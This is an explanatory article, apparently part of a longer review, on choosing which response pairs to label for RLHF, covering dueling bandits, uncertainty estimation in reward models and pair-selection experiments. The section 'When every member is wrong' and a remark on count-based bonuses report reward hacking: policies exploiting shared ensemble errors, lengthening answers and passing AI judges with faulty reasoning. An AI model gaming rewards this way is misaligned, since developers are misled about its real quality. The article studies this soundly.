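Optimism is one common way to balance learning against regret. The learner gives each response the highest score that is still plausible, called its upper confidence bound, and picks the response with the highest bound. In the example, the bounds are 1 for A, 2 for B and 0.5 for C, so the learner picks B, which is naturally compared with A. If B's score really is as high as its bound, the learner has found the best response. If it isn't, the labels lower B's bound until it falls below A's. C's score is also uncertain, but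 the learner doesn't use labels on C because its bound is too low.

Thompson sampling instead draws one possible set of scores at random from the learner's beliefs and picks the response with the highest score. The chance of picking a response therefore equals its chance of being the best under those beliefs, which is 60% for A and 40% for B. Exploration fades on its own as the learner becomes more certain.

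A duel needs two responses, so Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, propose a second, independent draw. In its simplest form, this would compare A with B 48% of the time, show A twice 36% of the time and show B twice 16% of the time. Comparing a response with itself provides no information, but a learner that has found the winner should be able to keep showing it. Because the learner could instead settle on an inferior response and keep pairing it with itself, Wu and Liu also use confidence bounds to exclude options that are unlikely to be the winner. Liu and colleagues use a simpler method for language models and redraw until the two responses differ, which in this example always gives A and B.

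Information-directed sampling weighs cost against learning explicitly. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, choose the action, or the random mix of actions, with the lowest value of

(expected regret)² / expected information about which action is best

The ratio is 0.5² / 0.154, or about 1.6, for A and B, and about 63 for B and C. It is infinite for A with A and for A with C, since neither comparison provides any information about which response is best. Because the regret is squared, a pair with twice the regret must provide four times the information to be equally attractive.

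All these methods favour comparing A with B here, but they can disagree when one response provides information about others. Suppose B's score depends on whether people like its table. Comparing two crude responses that differ only in whether they include a table might reveal this faster than comparing A with B, which differ in many ways. Optimism and Thompson sampling would never choose the crude pair, since neither response could be the best. Information-directed sampling could choose it, if the information were worth the regret. But the information can be very hard to calculate when there are many possible actions, and Russo and Van Roy describe their method as a design principle that needs a separate algorithm for each type of problem.

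### More responses than anyone could try

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, or about 10⁴⁷⁰. The regret limit that Yue, Broder and colleagues prove for K options is proportional to K, and Wu and Liu's general limit is proportional to K². Both limits are too large to be useful when K is 10⁴⁷⁰. Treating each token as an action doesn't solve the problem, because although there are only 50,000 choices at each step, the number of possible partial texts is still astronomical.

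Having many good answers can make the problem harder. The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) explains that double Thompson sampling breaks ties at random, so it tends to explore every potential winner and its regret grows with the number of winners. This matters in language because almost any good answer has many paraphrases that are just as good.

A learner therefore has to generalise, using labels on a few responses to predict people's choices between others. Theorists measure how far this is possible with the eluder dimension, which is the length of the longest list of responses in which each response's score remains uncertain even when the learner knows the scores of all the earlier ones. A score is uncertain if two scoring rules that the learner considers possible agree closely on the earlier responses but differ on this one.

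Suppose a response's score is a weighted sum of its accuracy, clarity and brevity, and only the weights are unknown. The scores of three sufficiently different responses determine the weights, and therefore every other score, so the eluder dimension is 3 however many responses there are. Now suppose one secret response scores 1 and all the rest score 0. This rule is just as simple to state, but any untested response might be the secret one, so the dimension is about 10⁴⁷⁰, the number of possible responses. Learning is feasible only if similar responses have related scores.

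A reward model that keeps most of its network fixed and fits weights to 4,000 features has an eluder dimension of roughly 4,000. Regret bounds can then depend on that number instead of the number of possible responses. These bounds hold only if the features capture what people care about, and selecting responses more cleverly can't make up for a missing feature.

### Limiting how poor the options may be

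Exploration can annoy users, especially early on, when the learner knows little and may show them two bad answers. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) considers a learner whose performance must stay close to that of a trusted baseline, such as the model already in use. The paper scores each response by its chance of beating the best one available, so the best response scores 50%. At every point, the scores of the better response in each pair so far must add up to at least 1 − α times the baseline's total.

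Suppose the baseline scores 40% every time and α is 10%, so the required average is 36%. Each round in which the learner shows a pair containing the baseline scores at least 40%, which adds at least 4 points to its allowance. A pair whose better response might score only 20% could fall 16 points short of the requirement, so the learner needs four such rounds before trying it.

This kind of limit is harder to enforce with comparisons than with numerical rewards. Earlier conservative algorithms track the lowest total reward the learner could have earned. Comparisons give information only about differences between scores, so the learner may never be sure of their absolute level. Deb and colleagues prove that using one of the earlier safety tests unchanged can make regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even when the learner knows the baseline's scores exactly. Their test instead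 uses bounds on the gap between a response and the best one.

The safe rounds also have to give the learner useful information. Comparing the baseline with itself is safe, but the result is a coin flip, so a learner that does this whenever it is uncertain will stay uncertain. Deb and colleagues instead pair the baseline with the response that should be most informative against it. For scores that are weighted sums of known features, they prove that the limit increases regret by an amount that doesn't keep growing with time, though their bound on this amount quadruples when α halves. In simulations, their algorithms always met the requirement, while unrestricted versions broke it early in nearly every setting.

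The guarantee covers only the better response in each pair. If A is the baseline, the learner can show A with C any number of times without violating the guarantee, however bad C is. That may be acceptable when a user can ignore the worse response, but not when reading it could do harm.

### When a response changes what comes next

In a conversation, the model's answer affects the user's next message, so the bandit assumption fails. The state now includes the user's replies, and the transitions are no longer deterministic because those replies can't be predicted with certainty. For example, annotators who see only the first exchange may rate a clarifying question below an immediate answer, even though the question may lead to a much better answer two messages later.

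Annotators who compare unfinished conversations have to guess how each will continue. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, model the choice by giving each excerpt

score = rewards so far + the value the person expects from there on

The bootstrapped return is a response's immediate reward plus the annotator's estimate of the value of the rest of the conversation. Two annotators who want the same thing can estimate it differently because they disagree about the model. Suppose an immediate answer is worth 1 and ends the conversation, while a clarifying question is worth −0.5 at first because it annoys the user. An annotator who expects the model to use the reply well might value the rest of the conversation at 2.5, for a total of 2, and would choose the question 73% of the time. Another who expects the model to ignore the reply might value it at 0.5, for a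 total of 0, and would choose the question only 27% of the time.

The usual method, which Christiano and colleagues popularised for video clips, adds up only the rewards within each excerpt, so this disagreement would look like a difference in taste. A later alternative scores each action by how close it is to the best one, but assumes that people's beliefs about the consequences are correct. If annotators wrongly expect the model to make good use of the reply to a clarifying question, they can appear to enjoy such questions for their own sake. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under certain assumptions, fitting both parts of their formula recovers what people want even when their expectations are wrong.

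They tested this with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach one corner of a five-by-five grid. One falsely believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the other side. The two made different choices, but the method recovered the same goal from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a lot of labels for 25 squares, and the simulated choices followed the model's formula exactly. Learning was faster when both clips ended on the same square, because the expected future was then the same for both and cancelled out. Complete answers to a single prompt have a similar advantage, since nothing follows either one, but two conversations rarely reach the same point.

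Agents that carry out long tasks also have to explore over many steps. An agent that switches plans at every step may never follow one long enough to find out whether it works. Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning extends Thompson sampling to this setting. The agent draws one hypothesis about how its environment works, follows the best plan under that hypothesis for a whole attempt, and updates its beliefs only at the end.

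Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, built such an agent from three language models. One keeps a written summary of what the agent knows and doesn't know, another proposes a hypothesis consistent with that summary, and the third acts on it. In the word game Wordle, a hypothesis is a possible target word. On tasks that required exploration, the agent explored considerably better than other designs. In an environment with random outcomes, its regret kept growing steadily with GPT-4o but matched the classic algorithm's with o1-mini. Even with o1-mini, performance declined as the environment got larger. These tasks supplied numerical rewards. With preference labels, the agent would learn only which of two whole attempts a person preferred, and would have to work out which of its many actions made the difference.

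## How can a system measure what it does not yet know about preferences?

A reward model can give two responses an equal chance of winning for two different reasons. Suppose it gives 50% for a pair of poems, one rhymed and one not, after annotators have split evenly over hundreds of similar pairs. It also gives 50% for a pair of legal contracts, though nobody has labelled anything like them. Another label on the poems would not change the estimate, but a label on the contracts could change it a lot. The uncertainty about the contracts is called epistemic because more data would remove it, while the split over the poems is noise.

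Only the contracts are worth labeling, because the developer already knows that the score gap for the poems is about zero. An evenly split choice carries the most information about a score gap, as explained earlier, but only while the gap is unknown.

Separating the two cases takes a prediction about two annotators rather than one. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) make this point in *Epistemic Neural Networks* with a drawing that might be a rabbit or a duck. Suppose that 90% of people would prefer the same contract, and that either contract is equally likely to be the favourite.

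| | Poems | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator picks A | 50% | 50% |
| Both annotators pick A | 25% | 41% |
| Second picks A, if the first did | 50% | 82% |

*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, gives the same split as a sum. If p is the chance that a person picks A,

variance of a label = variance of p + average of p(1 − p)

The variance of p is the epistemic part of the total variance, and the rest is noise. For the poems, p is certainly 0.5, so the epistemic part is 0 and the noise is 0.25. For the contracts, p is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, so the epistemic part is 0.16 and the noise is 0.09. Both totals are 0.25, so a single prediction doesn't show the difference.

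Some reward models predict a spread as well as a score for each response, but the spread usually measures noise in the feedback rather than how much the model has yet to learn. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) illustrates the difference with a coin. After five heads in ten flips, a reasonable estimate of the chance of heads is 50%, give or take 14 points. After 500 heads in 1,000 flips, the margin is under 2 points, but the next flip is just as unpredictable. To decide what to explore, a learner needs to know the margin on its estimate, not the unpredictability of individual flips.

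What counts as noise also depends on the model's inputs. If they identified the annotator making each choice, the model might predict the split over the poems quite well.

### Disagreement between reward models

An ordinary reward model gives each response a single score with no margin of error. The most common remedy is to train an ensemble, a set of reward models with different random starting points, and measure how much they disagree.

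In the earlier example about answer length, a straight line and a curve fitted the early labels equally well but made opposite predictions about whether people would prefer a 200-word answer or a 400-word one. An ensemble that included both would show that this pair needs a label.

To turn disagreement into a number, each member scores both responses, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts the gap into a choice probability. The measure is the variance of those probabilities across the members. Here are three members and three pairs:

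| Pair | Score gaps | Chance that A wins | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 0.1, 0, −0.1 | 52%, 50%, 48% | 50% | 0.0004 |
| Contracts | 2, 0, −2 | 88%, 50%, 12% | 50% | 0.097 |
| A good answer and gibberish | 7, 5, 3 | 99.9%, 99.3%, 95.3% | 98% | 0.0004 |

For the contracts, the probabilities differ from their average by 0.381, 0 and 0.381, and the mean of the squared differences is 0.097. The members' score gaps vary just as much for the good answer and the gibberish, but all three members predict the same winner, so the label would probably match their prediction.

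Using probabilities also avoids mistaking a difference in zero point for disagreement. A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so two members can give a choice the same probability even when their scores are far apart. *RewardUQ* measures the spread of scores, so it adds a penalty that keeps each member's scores centred on zero.

Training ten full reward models takes ten times as much computation as training one, so researchers often train several small networks, called heads, on the output of one shared language model. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) used ten heads on a frozen model. *RewardUQ* also tests eight sets of adapters, which are small groups of extra weights spread through the network's layers. Adapters need more computation than heads, but they let the reward models differ in how they process the text as well as in how they score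 the result.

Dropout can replace a separately trained ensemble and takes less compute. It switches off random parts of one trained network and treats each version as a member of the ensemble. But Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer prove that copying every example in the dataset a thousand times wouldn't change the spread of the members' predictions. The spread is therefore a poor guide to what the model would learn from the next label.

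### Why random priors keep members apart

Members that learn from the same labels can end up making the same guess where there are no labels, and the ensemble then looks certain when it shouldn't. In their 2018 paper, Osband and colleagues propose giving each member a second, random network that training never changes. The member's output is the sum of this fixed prior and a trained part. Suppose annotators' choices show that the gap for one pair is 2, while another pair resembles nothing in the data:

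| Member | Labelled pair: prior + trained part | Unfamiliar pair: prior + trained part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0 | −1.5 + 0.1 = −1.4 |
| 2 | −0.5 + 2.5 = 2.0 | 0.4 + 0.0 = 0.4 |
| 3 | −1.5 + 3.5 = 2.0 | 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6 |

Training makes each member's trained part compensate for its own prior on the labelled pair, so the sums agree. It doesn't do this on the unfamiliar pair, so the members' predictions there continue to differ until similar pairs are labelled. For a linear model with bell-curve noise, this procedure gives exactly the uncertainty that Bayesian statistics prescribes, provided each member also trains on slightly perturbed data. For large networks it is an approximation, and the developer must choose the size of the priors. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) found that adding priors was crucial to making an ensemble's joint predictions better than those of an ordinary ensemble.

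Asghari and colleagues apply this design to a nine-billion-parameter reward model. The shared network, or backbone, feeds 100 members and a separate head that gives the best single estimate. Each member consists of a fixed prior network and a trained one, both with two hidden layers, which are 256 units wide in the prior and 1,024 in the trained network. An extra input, the epistemic index, is a number from 0 to 100 that selects the single estimate or one of the members. A network with such an input is called an epistemic neural network. The additions make up well under 5% of the parameters.

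After each batch of 64 labels, training updates the backbone and the single-estimate head. It then freezes the backbone and updates the 100 trained networks, leaving the priors unchanged. To choose a pair, the system runs each of sixteen responses through the backbone once, and the members produce 1,600 scores. The sixteen responses form 120 pairs, so the system computes 12,000 choice probabilities from these scores with simple arithmetic.

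The example of "positive" and "Neutral." came from this calculation before the reward model had received any labels, so the variance reflected only the random networks and whatever the backbone had learned from text. This still put "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." at the bottom of the list, presumably because the backbone represents them almost identically and even a random network gives similar inputs similar scores.

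A variant called the epinet replaces the separate members with one small network that takes a random vector as its index. Each draw of the vector acts as a new member. On ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying photographs, *Epistemic Neural Networks* reports better joint predictions from an epinet than from a 100-member ensemble. The whole model had fewer parameters than two ensemble members.

### Confidence regions, gradients and counts

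Another approach calculates uncertainty directly from the pairs that annotators have already compared. Describe each response by a list of features, and let d be the difference between two responses' features. Then

uncertainty of the score gap = √(d × H⁻¹ × d)

where H is a grid of numbers that records how thoroughly the labelled pairs cover each kind of difference. Suppose the only features are length and accuracy, and H starts at 1 for each. After 99 labels on pairs that differ by one unit of length and not at all in accuracy, H is 100 for length and still 1 for accuracy. A new pair that differs by one unit of length has an uncertainty of √(1/100) = 0.1. One that differs by one unit of accuracy has an uncertainty of 1. A multiple of this figure on either side of the estimated gap gives a confidence region.

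In the simplest version, the features come from the last layer of a frozen language model. Exact calculations weight each labelled pair by p(1 − p), but researchers often drop the weights because they change whenever the scores do. The uncertainty then depends on which pairs annotators compared, not on their choices, so even a very surprising choice doesn't raise it.

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ACTIVEDPO*, adapt the formula to DPO, where the policy itself implies the scores. Their features are gradients, which show how much a small change in each parameter would change a response's score. With a linear head, the gradient is just the list of features, so this generalises the simpler version. One round works as follows:

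1. The current policy writes three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gives 3,000 pairs.
2. The system computes each response's gradient for a set of adapter weights, about 1–2% the size of the model.
3. A random projection compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers while roughly preserving how similar the gradients are. The system then scales them all to the same size.
4. It picks the pair with the highest uncertainty, adds that pair to the grid and recalculates, until it has 50 pairs.
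5. Annotators label the 50 pairs, DPO updates the policy, and the next round begins with new responses.

Recalculating after each pick keeps near-duplicates out of the batch. This is possible because the formula doesn't use the labels. The scaling in step 3 stops response length from affecting the choice, although the paper is inconsistent about whether longer responses have larger or smaller gradients. The scaling helped on long-form questions but made little difference on summaries.

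Lin and colleagues use the policy's own gradients because different models may need different labels. They fine-tuned one two-billion-parameter model on two separate datasets, then trained both versions on three sets of preferences. One set gave the best win rate for one version and the worst for the other. This supports tailoring the labels to the model, but it doesn't show that gradients are the best way. The proof behind the measure applies to very wide, fully connected networks, and the researchers argue, but have not proved, that it extends to language models.

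If every response has a feature of its own, the same formula reduces to counting, and the uncertainty is roughly 1/√(number of times the response has appeared). A response that has appeared 4 times gets 0.5, and one that has appeared 100 times gets 0.1. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) build on this in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*. Long responses almost never repeat exactly, so they estimate the count with coin flips. Each time a response appears, the system gives it a random label of +1 or −1, and a small network learns to predict the label from the response's features. The best prediction is the average of the labels so far, and after m appearances the square of that average is 1/m on average. A small output therefore means that the response, or one much like it, has appeared often.

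The researchers use this count as a bonus when training the policy. The count has a weakness as a guide to labelling, because a response can be new without being informative. A response padded with odd words differs every time, but people's reaction to it is easy to predict. One of the models in the study began writing answers about 5% longer in the final round, and the researchers suspect that the bonus rewarded length as if it were novelty.

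### The variety of the model's own answers

Some methods skip the reward model and measure how much the policy's responses to a prompt vary, usually by computing their entropy. The entropy is 1 bit if the policy gives "positive" and "Neutral." half the time each, and 0.47 bits if the split is 90–10.

The policy's entropy measures variation in what it writes, not in what people would choose. An even split between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." has an entropy of 1 bit, though a label comparing them would teach the system almost nothing. Entropy can also miss what the system doesn't know, which may be a worse error. RLHF tends to make responses more alike, so a trained policy can have almost no entropy on a prompt even if nobody has ever judged its answer.

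The appeal of entropy is its price. The other methods cost more:

| Estimator | Work for each new response | Extra storage |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate reward models | Ten passes through a full network | Nine more networks |
| 100 heads with fixed priors | One pass, plus the heads | Under 5% more parameters |
| 4,000 linear features | One pass | 16 million numbers |
| ActiveDPO's gradients | One pass forwards and one back | 67 million numbers, plus 8,192 per response |
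| Coin-flip counts | One pass, plus a tiny network | A tiny network |
| Entropy | None beyond sampling responses | None |

Lin and colleagues argue, reasonably, that human labels cost far more than the extra computing. With a cheap AI judge, though, a developer might do better to label all 3,000 pairs than to compute 3,000 gradients to choose 50.

### Testing the estimates

Calibration is the most familiar test. Choices that a reward model gives a 70% chance should occur about 70% of the time. *RewardUQ* applied this test to ensembles of heads, ensembles of adapters, dropout and linear features, using language models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The average difference between predicted and actual frequencies was usually below 10 percentage points.

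No estimator was consistently best, and the starting model affected results more than the choice of method. Linear features and ensembles of heads, which both depend on a frozen network, did well when that network had already been trained as a reward model on 26 million preference pairs. On a general language model, they fell behind the methods that adjust the network itself. This is a drawback for active collection, because frozen features work best for developers who already have plenty of labels. Gains also diminished as models grew larger, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

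*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) reports a similar pattern on three preference datasets. Dropout, ensembles and several interval methods generally beat a baseline with no uncertainty estimate, but they performed inconsistently. The labels may be partly responsible. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) points out that standard training records a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same choice, and recommends keeping the annotator's degree of confidence.

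Calibration doesn't distinguish the poems from the contracts, however, because a 50% prediction is well calibrated for both. Checking whether the confidence bounds are correct isn't enough either, because bounds of 0% and 100% would always be correct. *RewardUQ* therefore also scores estimators higher for being confident when they are right and lower for being confident when they are wrong. It does not test whether better estimates lead to better training.

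Joint prediction is a more direct test. In the contracts example, a model that treats two annotators' choices as independent gives each combination a probability of 25%, and its average loss is 1.39. A model that allows for the unknown favourite gives 41% to each matching pair of choices and 9% to each mismatch, and its average loss is 1.16. Both models have the same loss on single choices, 0.69.

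Dwaracherla and colleagues found this pattern in reward models trained on 40,000 simulated choices. A single reward model and their ten-member ensemble predicted individual choices about equally well, but the ensemble was much better at joint predictions. They also followed one pair of responses in which the simulated annotator preferred the first 57.5% of the time. The ensemble's estimate dropped below 50% at times, but its margin of error still included the right answer, and further labels corrected the estimate. A system guided by a single reward model made the same mistake and didn't recover. This is one selected example, but it shows how a margin of error can keep a learner from abandoning a good response too early.

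Joint predictions also matter for decisions. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) describes a set of options that each give a reward half the time, except for one that gives a reward either always or never. Every option has a 50% chance of giving a reward on the first try, so predictions about single tries can't identify the one worth testing. In the paper's simulations, methods with better joint predictions also tended to make better decisions.

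### When every member is wrong

An ensemble gives no warning if all its members make the same mistake. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) trained policies against ensembles of reward models and looked for five ways of earning high scores without improving the text. The ensembles prevented none of them, because every member scored the tricks highly. In one case, the responses doubled in length because every member had learned the straight line described in the earlier length example.

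Adding members to an ensemble doesn't reduce the errors they all share. Suppose each member's estimate of a gap has an individual error of about 1 point and a shared error of another point. Averaging 100 members cuts the individual error to about 0.1 but leaves the shared error at 1. As *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains, disagreement among members reflects only the individual error. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that an ensemble of unbiased reward models overcomes this kind of exploitation as the number of members grows, but warns that models fine-tuned from the same base often share flaws.

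Using several AI judges has the same limitation. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a group of models judged solutions to mathematics problems during training. Late in the run, the scores they gave kept rising while the solutions became less accurate, because the policy had learned faulty patterns of reasoning that most of the judges accepted.

The ensembles that need the least compute are especially prone to shared errors, since all their heads receive the same features. If the backbone represents a summary with the correct salary and one with the wrong salary almost identically, 100 heads will give the two summaries similar scores. Random priors can't fix this when they use those features too. Asghari and colleagues' backbone keeps learning from new labels, so it may come to represent the difference, but a frozen one never will. Asghari and colleagues suggest modelling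 uncertainty deeper in the network. A developer can also look for shared errors by having annotators label a random sample of pairs, including some on which every ensemble member agrees.

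## Which two responses should be compared?

An ensemble of reward models gives each candidate response an estimated score and a margin of error, but a developer still needs a rule for using these to choose which two to compare. The pair that most improves the reward model may be a poor example for training the policy. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested the six rules below and some simpler baselines.

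### Six rules for one prompt

Suppose a prompt has four candidate responses:

| Response | Estimated score | Uncertainty | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 to 1.1 |
| C | 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.8 to 1.2 |
| D | −1.0 | 0.2 | −1.2 to −0.8 |

Each range extends one uncertainty either side of the estimate. A's lead over C could be as large as 1.3 − (−0.8) = 2.1 or as small as 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5. The Bradley-Terry formula turns those gaps into an 89.1% and a 37.8% chance that A wins. The same arithmetic for every pair gives:

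| Pair | Possible gap | Chance that the first response wins |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | −0.4 to 0.6 | 40.1% to 64.6% |
| A and C | −0.5 to 2.1 | 37.8% to 89.1% |
| A and D | 1.5 to 2.5 | 81.8% to 92.4% |
| B and C | −0.5 to 1.9 | 37.8% to 87.0% |
| B and D | 1.5 to 2.3 | 81.8% to 90.9% |
| C and D | 0 to 2.4 | 50.0% to 91.7% |

Random selection ignores the scores and gives each of the six pairs the same chance.

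InfoMax picks the pair with the widest range of probabilities, which is A and C at 89.1 − 37.8 = 51.3 points, just ahead of B and C at 49.2. The range for A and D is only about 11 points because A would almost certainly win.

Double Thompson sampling draws a score for each response from its range, and repeats this until two different responses have scored highest. If every score in a range is equally likely, A scores highest in 62% of draws, B in 29%, C in 8% and D in none. The rule therefore compares A with B 75% of the time, A with C 19% and B with C 6%. Wu and Liu's original algorithm records the wins for every pair of options. That doesn't work when each prompt has new responses, so the language-model versions draw scores instead.

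MaxMinLCB, where LCB stands for "lower confidence bound", compares responses by their worst case, meaning their lowest plausible chance of winning against any one other response. This is 37.8% for A (against C), 35.4% for B (against A), 10.9% for C and 7.6% for D. The rule picks A, which has the highest of these values, and pairs it with C, the response that A's 37.8% was measured against.

InfoMax and MaxMinLCB agree here only because C might be good. If C's estimate fell to −0.5 and its uncertainty stayed the same, InfoMax would pick C and D, which are both poor. MaxMinLCB would switch to A and B, the pair that double Thompson sampling would always choose.

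Melikidze and colleagues designed the last two rules to find pairs with a large difference in quality. DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one response has the highest plausible chance of beating the other, which in this example is A over D at 92.4%. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) takes the response with the highest draw in one set and the response with the lowest draw in another. D always has the lowest draw in this example, so DRTS compares it with A 62% of the time, with B 29% and with C 8%.

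The reward model would learn little from a label comparing A with D, because the result is almost certain. DRTS and DeltaUCB still choose such pairs because the pairs may be good training examples for the policy.

How a system calculates uncertainty can also change which pair InfoMax selects. Suppose "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." each have a score of 0 and an uncertainty of 1. Melikidze and colleagues calculate each response's range separately, so the scores could differ by up to 2 in either direction. The first response's chance of winning then ranges from 12% to 88%, which makes the pair look very informative. Dwaracherla and colleagues instead measure how much the ensemble disagrees about the outcome. That disagreement is tiny for near-duplicates, so their version correctly ignores the pair.

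### Finding the best of a hundred responses

Double Thompson sampling did best in the early work on language models. In Dwaracherla and colleagues' 2024 experiments, a small model, Gemini Nano, wrote 100 responses to each prompt, and a selection rule picked two to compare. The simulated annotator was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro and trained on Anthropic's preference data. Its choices were noisy enough that two labels on the same pair matched only about 62% of the time. After every 32 labels, the researchers updated a small reward model that used Gemini Nano's frozen network, but they never updated Gemini Nano itself.

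Progress was measured on 2,048 new prompts. Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses to each, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. The win rate was the average probability that the simulated annotator would prefer this response to a single ordinary one from Gemini Nano.

The researchers compared random selection, InfoMax, double Thompson sampling and Boltzmann exploration, which favours responses with high predicted scores and ignores uncertainty. Double Thompson sampling had the highest average win rate over five runs. It needed about a tenth as many labels to match the win rate that random selection reached with 30,000. The percentage saving in labels appeared to grow with the amount of feedback.

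InfoMax did very well at first but later fell far behind. The researchers suggest that it kept selecting comparisons that gave information about scores, whether or not that information would help find good responses. For example, it may have continued to refine the score of a response already known to be poor, as in the comparison of C and D above.

The win-rate test suits double Thompson sampling because a reward model that has to pick the best of 100 responses needs to be most accurate about the top few, and double Thompson sampling collects its labels on those. Errors about bad responses matter only if they make one rank first. The researchers also tried pairing the highest-scoring response with others drawn more or less at random, which would often produce a large gap in quality. This did no better than ordinary Boltzmann exploration.

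### Choosing pairs to train a policy

Melikidze and colleagues got nearly the opposite result when they used the selected pairs to train a policy with DPO. Their procedure was:

1. Thirty open models from 12 families, with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, each wrote a response to every prompt in a set of about 60,000.
2. An ensemble of 20 heads on a frozen reward model estimated each response's score and uncertainty.
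3. A selection rule picked two of the thirty responses.
4. An AI judge scored both from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, and the response with the higher average won.
5. The ensemble learned from the new labels after every 64 prompts.

When the dataset was complete, the researchers used it to train an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with DPO. They tested the model on mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and chat. They also trained an ordinary reward model on the same pairs and measured its accuracy on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2.

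Two of the baselines also aim for a large gap between the two responses. MaxMin has the judge score all thirty responses and pairs the best with the worst. DeltaQwen always labels a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as better than one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, without using a judge. In the table, a gain of 0.1 means ten percentage points.

| Rule | Mean gain after DPO | Gain in reward-model accuracy | Average score of chosen response | Average score of rejected response |
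|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaQwen | 0.137 | 0.100 | 4.55 | 2.92 |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.312 | 4.75 | 1.97 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 | 4.71 | 2.11 |
| MaxMin | 0.111 | 0.318 | 4.93 | 1.61 |
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 | 4.52 | 3.56 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 | 4.86 | 4.58 |
| InfoMax | 0.016 | 0.297 | 3.67 | 3.16 |
| MaxMinLCB | 0.016 | 0.230 | 4.86 | 4.68 |

Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB found excellent responses, as intended. But the rejected responses were nearly as good as the chosen ones, and the policy learned less from these pairs than from random ones. InfoMax mostly picked responses from small, older models, whose responses vary so much in quality that the ensemble could not predict it well.

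The advantage of DRTS and DeltaUCB over random selection in DPO training seems real, though the figures above overstate it a little. Averaged over five repeat runs, the gains were 0.114 for DRTS and 0.101 for DeltaUCB. The researchers tried up to twelve combinations of settings for each rule that uses the ensemble and kept the one with the best final results, while random selection had no such settings to tune. Scores on the chat benchmark also changed much more than scores on the others. Without that benchmark, DRTS gains 0.083 and random selection 0.036, so the lead is smaller in absolute terms but still clear. On three other sets of prompts, both rules beat random selection by 0.047 to 0.068.

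The evidence on reward-model accuracy is weaker. InfoMax beat random selection by 0.019, just below the 0.02 the researchers count as a significant difference. It was ahead on two of the other three prompt sets and behind by 0.054 on the third. DeltaUCB beat random selection on all four sets in single runs. But in the five repeat runs on the original prompts, it averaged 0.282 and DRTS averaged 0.277, about what random selection scored in its single run.

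Double Thompson sampling produced one of the least accurate reward models on RewardBench 2, although it had produced the best one in the 2024 test. RewardBench 2 covers factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and other skills, whereas the 2024 test measured how well the reward model could find the best response among candidates from the same source as its training data. A reward model trained almost entirely on excellent responses may rank such responses well but still miss an ordinary mistake.

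It is also unclear how much DRTS and DeltaUCB gain from estimating uncertainty. None of the rules simply paired the responses with the highest and lowest predicted scores. MaxMin pairs the responses that the judge itself scored highest and lowest, with no uncertainty estimate, and its result was close to those of DRTS and DeltaUCB. The ensemble's frozen network had already been trained as a reward model, so it could probably tell good responses from bad ones almost from the start.

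### Learning from the difference

DRTS and DeltaUCB draw on the delta learning hypothesis of Geng and colleagues, who improved an 8-billion-parameter model with pairs of responses written by two smaller models. According to the hypothesis, a model can improve by learning from a pair even if neither response is better than what it already writes, as long as the chosen response is better than the rejected one in some useful way.

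In one test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained to prefer its own responses to those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Its average score on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Supervised fine-tuning on the same chosen responses lowered the score to 62.7, and reversing the preferences lowered it to 63.2. The gain is small, but it can't have come from imitating better answers, because the model had written every chosen response itself.

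Geng and colleagues then built 21 datasets by pairing Qwen models of seven sizes. The gains from DPO grew with the average difference in quality between chosen and rejected responses until it reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, and then levelled off. Two datasets made the trained model worse. Both paired chosen responses from the 72-billion-parameter model with rejected responses from another strong model, the 32- or 14-billion-parameter one. During training, the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected responses fell. The researchers suspect that the model was learning to avoid good behaviour, since even the rejected responses were much better than its own.

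Double Thompson sampling produces pairs of strong answers. If a product needs the best available answer, it helps to know which of two excellent answers people prefer. But DPO uses that label to raise one answer's probability relative to the other's, even if the policy can't yet write anything as good as either. Many differences between answers of similar quality are also incidental, such as the choice of example, and don't consistently distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones across the dataset.

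The levelling-off at 0.55 doesn't fully explain the 2026 results, however. Random pairs had an average gap of 0.96, already above 0.55, but the policy still learned much less from them than from DRTS pairs, which averaged 2.78. The two studies used different judges and measured the gap differently. Geng and colleagues assumed that the larger model's response was better, so pairs in which it was worse lowered their average gap.

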